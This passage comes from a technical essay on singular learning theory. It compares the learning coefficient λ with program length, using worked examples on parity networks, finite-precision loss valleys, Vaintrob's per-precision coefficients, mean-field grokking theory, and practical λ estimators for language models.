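If the output weights are 2, −6, 10, −14 and so on, the network computes the parity of s. If all ten output weights are 2, it computes s². For example, when s = 3, the first three units output 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the rest output zero. The parity weights then give 5 − 9 + 5 = 1, and the equal weights give 5 + 3 + 1 = 9.

With a squared-error loss, these two solutions have exactly the same λ. The units fire on the same inputs in both, and no input lies on a threshold. Near either solution, the output depends only on the products of each unit's output weight with its incoming weights and bias. Because no output weight is zero, those products can vary in the same ways in both networks. Each unit has 102 weights and one rescaling direction, so λ is at most 10 · 101/2 = 505. Spare units that never fire would not raise λ. The two functions also have programs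 of about the same length.

The two targets give gradient descent different information during training. Suppose the input bits are random. When the target is s², switching a relevant bit from 0 to 1 raises the average answer by 10, and switching an irrelevant bit has no effect, so training can pick out the relevant bits one at a time. When the target is parity, switching any single bit leaves the average at one half. The same is true for any group of bits that omits at least one of the ten relevant bits, so a network that uses only nine of them does no better than one that uses none.

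The difficulty thus lies in reaching the solution, while λ describes only the solution's neighbourhood. In the discussion by Lucius and colleagues, Kaarel compared parity with the wheel, a simple idea that people can invent but evolution struggles to reach by small changes. Dmitry added that networks often end up with a solution more modular than the best one, because training can build the modules separately. Such failures don't count against either claim about λ and short programs, since neither claim implies that training will find the solution.

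According to Skalse, the identity function on bit strings is another short program that is very hard for fully connected networks to learn. He offers it as a counterexample to the idea that every function of low Kolmogorov complexity takes up a large volume of parameter space. The simple but rare outputs of random networks also illustrate that a simple function can take up little volume. However, difficulty in training is only indirect evidence about volume or λ, as parity shows.

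## Finite data and limited numerical precision

A weight with a million arbitrary digits can have a low λ because λ describes behavior as the error goes to zero, a limit no trained network reaches. With n examples, Bayesian learning barely distinguishes solutions whose losses differ by less than about 1/n, and a computer rounds every weight to a limited number of digits. At these scales, a direction in weight space can look much flatter than it does in the limit.

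### A valley with two exponents

Take a single weight w between −1 and 1, with the loss

L(w) = δw² + w⁴,

where δ is a small positive number. The two terms are equal when w² = δ, and each is then δ². If ε is well above δ², the w⁴ term determines how far w can move, so V(ε) ≈ ε^(1/4). If ε is well below δ², the quadratic term does, and V(ε) ≈ (ε/δ)^(1/2). The true λ is therefore 1/2 for every positive δ, and falls to 1/4 only if δ is exactly zero.

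The table uses δ = 10⁻⁴, so the change happens around ε = 10⁻⁸. The local exponent is the slope of log V(ε) against log ε at that tolerance.

| Tolerance ε | V(ε) | Bits, −log₂ V(ε) | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0998 | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0308 | 5.0 | 0.26 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0079 | 7.0 | 0.36 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0010 | 10.0 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 13.3 | 0.50 |

A learner with 10,000 examples works at a tolerance of about 10⁻⁴, where the weight counts for only 1/4. The weight would count in full only with far more than 10⁸ examples. With w²⁰ in place of w⁴, the exponent at coarse tolerances would be 1/20, so the weight would count for almost nothing there but still count in full at fine enough tolerances.

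Something similar happens in ordinary networks. If the correct output includes even a tiny contribution from the one-input tanh unit described earlier, the unit adds 1 to λ instead of 1/2. But when there are too few examples to detect that contribution, the posterior behaves as if the unit were idle.

Rounding can hide the finer exponent altogether. If a computer stores w in steps of 0.01, the smallest non-zero loss is 2 × 10⁻⁸, where the local exponent is still 1/3. The exponent approaches 1/2 only at smaller non-zero losses, which the stored weight cannot produce.

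### A learning coefficient at each precision

Dmitry Vaintrob, who made the 2023 estimates for modular addition with Panickssery, proposes defining a learning coefficient at every precision as the number of extra bits needed to halve the error. The number of bits for a given error is −log₂ of the probability that a random program, or a random setting of the weights, does the task to within that error. Vaintrob limits the size of the weights and adds a little noise after each operation, which makes precision finer than the noise meaningless and so stops a single weight from storing unlimited information in its digits.

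Vaintrob interprets the coefficient as a measure of the efficiency of a circuit, a part of the network that contributes its own evidence about the answer. An image classifier might have one circuit that detects noses and another that detects ears. If their evidence is independent, each circuit cuts the error by a fixed factor, regardless of the other circuits. A circuit's coefficient is the number of bits needed to specify the circuit divided by the number of times it halves the error, so efficient circuits have low coefficients. The numbers below are invented.

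| Circuit | Cost in bits | Factor by which it cuts the error | Bits per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | 20 | 1,024 | 2 |
| Rule for a special case | 30 | 32 | 6 |
| Table of exceptions | 1,000 | 4 | 500 |

The most efficient way to reduce the error is to use the general rule first, then the special case, then the table of exceptions. The coefficient is 2 until the error has fallen by a factor of about 1,000, then 6, then 500. This ordering is Vaintrob's spectrum from generalisation to memorisation. A coefficient measured only at very small errors would reflect the table and provide no information about the general rule.

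The spectrum depends on the assumption of independence. Without it, the coefficient can fall as precision increases. Suppose two separate regions of weight space solve a task, with volumes ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/4)/1,000. The first region is larger until ε falls to 10⁻¹². Below that, the second is larger, so the coefficient drops from 1/2 to 1/4.

Training does not necessarily follow the spectrum either. Vaintrob expects it to favour small circuits and to depend less on their efficiency. On modular addition, networks often learn most of the memorising circuits first, then the general ones all at about the same time.

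### Wide networks and the infinite-data limit

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts that Watanabe's formula becomes exact if the network stays fixed while the number of examples grows, but argues that realistic networks have too many weights for this limit to be relevant. In the worst case, the number of examples the formula requires is exponential in some power of the number of weights.

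Exact degeneracy is also fragile, because almost any small change to a loss like w⁴ adds a quadratic term. If a network's real solution differs slightly from the idealised one used to explain its degeneracy, the infinite-data λ may be close to d/2, lowered only by exact symmetries such as rescaling. The low values researchers measure would then come from approximate degeneracy, which disappears in the infinite-data limit.

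This argument is strongest for smooth units. A ReLU unit that never fires stays exactly free when the correct function changes slightly, as long as the network can match the new function without it. The same is true of a table entry that a Turing machine never reads.

Vaintrob gives two examples in which the limit makes the wrong prediction. One is modular addition with a squared-error loss. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) applies mean-field theory, a method from physics, to this task. The theory treats each hidden unit's input weights as an independent draw from a single distribution. Before grokking, this distribution is centred on zero. During grokking, some units specialise in the task while the rest still fluctuate around zero, and afterwards all have specialised. The output sums many units, so it can be nearly right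 even if no single unit has precise weights.

In such a theory, moving N units from their prior distribution φ to a new distribution P adds

N · ∫ P log(P/φ)

to the free energy. This cost is proportional to the width of the network, and the integral has no reason to be a rational number. Watanabe's theorem predicts a leading term of λ log n with a rational λ. According to Vaintrob, experiments confirm the mean-field prediction, which in an idealised setting holds until n is exponential in the number of units.

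Mean-field theory has its own weakness, because it assumes an infinitely wide network. Rubin and colleagues also replace sums over the training examples with integrals, which removes the difference between training and test performance from the theory. The example is good evidence that the leading term depends on whether width or data grows faster. It is less clear which limit better describes the networks of 48 and 1,024 units in which researchers estimated λ during grokking.

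The other example is a two-layer linear network that has to reproduce a given matrix. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions. The reduced-rank formula depends only on how many of these values are nonzero. But Vaintrob says that in trained networks, most singular values roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th largest is i^(−α) with α between about 0.3 and 0.5.

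Suppose α = 0.5 and there are 1,000 singular values. The 100th is 0.1 and the 101st is 0.0995. To treat the matrix as having rank 100, n must be much larger than 1/0.1² = 100, so that the 100th value counts in full, and much smaller than 1/0.0995² ≈ 101, so that the 101st counts as zero. No n meets both conditions. The discarded values are also not negligible, since they contribute 31% of the sum of squares of all the singular values.

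Vaintrob concludes that no cutoff gives even the right growth rate for the free energy. The essay omits most of that calculation, and Vaintrob concedes that fitting one matrix while freezing the other layers may be a poor model of learning in general.

### What practical estimators measure

Vaintrob acknowledges that limit theorems often work well with far less data than the worst case would require. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, estimates of λ from finite data agreed with the theoretical values for deep linear networks. But those values assume exact ranks, so the agreement doesn't answer the objection about matrices whose singular values have no gap.

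A better defence is that the estimators never take the limit, so their estimates are already coefficients at a finite precision. If the walk has inverse temperature β and no pull towards its starting point, its estimate for δw² + w⁴ is about 1/4 when nβ is well below 1/δ², and approaches 1/2 only when nβ is well above 1/δ².

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, develop this idea for language models. They use singular values to separate the statistical patterns in text into modes and then discard the weakest, which leaves a simpler, effective distribution. Suppose that discarding these modes changes the loss by less than B and its gradient by less than A everywhere the walk goes. They prove that, with enough data and a constant step size, the estimate then changes by at most about

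nβ · Q · A / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβ · B,

where γ is the strength of the pull, Q limits how fast the loss can change, and M limits how fast its gradient can change. A larger β loosens the bound, so the estimate may respond to weaker modes, such as rarer word pairs. Chen and Murfet conclude that the temperature sets the resolution of the measurement. This may also explain why estimates are stable for language models whose weights are not at a minimum of the full loss, since those weights may be near a minimum of the effective one.

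The theorem assumes that the discarded modes hardly affect the model, and Chen and Murfet give only plausibility arguments for this. The theorem also requires M to be below γ/(nβ), which is 30 at the settings they report for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They found no measurement of M for a large language model, but cite a value of 150 for a small image classifier. Moderate changes to the settings would raise the limit above 150, but not to many times that value.

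As with the grokking estimates, the result depends heavily on the settings. Urdshals and colleagues, who used quantised weights as a code, set nβ = 30 and γ = 300. At those settings, the weight in the example above would add only about 0.001 to the estimate, because the pull typically keeps it within about 0.06 of zero. Their estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and they list these unrealistic values among the method's serious problems. The theoretically recommended temperature was too unstable to use. Still, with the settings fixed for each model, the estimates were nearly linear in compressibility over much of training.

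### Smaller terms in the free energy

With finite data, the smaller terms in the free energy can also determine which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. At 10,000 examples, raising the multiplicity m by four lowers the free energy by 8.9 through the −(m−1) log log n term, which is almost as much as lowering λ by one does (9.2).

Murfet and Troiani expect some of these smaller terms to play a significant role in program synthesis, and call λ a starting point for the theory. Running time is one reason to agree. Suppose a noisy Turing machine reads a table entry k times in each run, and any single misreading makes the answer wrong. If each read goes wrong with a small probability w, the answer is wrong with a probability of about kw. Keeping the excess loss below 1/n then takes

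½ log₂ n + log₂ k

bits for the entry, apart from a constant that does not depend on n or k. The entry adds 1/2 to λ whatever k is. But at 10,000 examples the term with n is 6.6 bits, while the term with k is 10 bits if the machine reads the entry 1,000 times.

A program with 100 such entries takes about 1,660 bits, while a program with 200 entries that the machine reads only once takes about 1,330. The longer program has the larger volume, even though its λ is 100 and the shorter program's is 50. The shorter program has the larger volume only after a million examples.

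### Counting bits at a fixed precision

Replacing λ with −log₂ V(ε) at a chosen tolerance ε avoids taking the limit and makes it easier to defend the claim that degenerate solutions correspond to short programs. If a fraction 2^(−b) of all weight settings is within the tolerance, about b bits plus a description of the architecture specify a network that works to within ε, by much the same counting argument as for C(w\*, ε, f). The number with a million digits is no longer a counterexample, because a short program can store as many digits as the tolerance requires.

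With finite data and limited precision, the claim that short programs give rise to degenerate solutions is harder to defend because constant factors matter, including the reduction in parameter volume from keeping leftover ReLU units inactive. A short program may also occupy little volume if it runs for a long time. Defending the claim at a fixed precision would require something like Bushnaq's second conjecture.

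The number of bits also lacks much of the mathematical convenience of λ. A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse leaves λ the same, as does switching to another prior that is smooth and positive near the solution, but either can change the number of bits. The exact formulas for λ in linear networks and other simple models no longer apply, and which of two solutions needs fewer bits can depend on the tolerance. Because V(ε) uses the average loss, the short program may also give very different answers from the network on rare inputs.

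The number of bits is also harder to measure. An estimate at one temperature gives only the slope at one precision, so finding the total number of bits requires adding up the slopes at every coarser precision. In the table for δw² + w⁴, going from a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹² takes 10 more bits. Using the slope at 10⁻⁴ for the whole range would give 6.7 bits, and the slope at 10⁻¹² would give 13.3.
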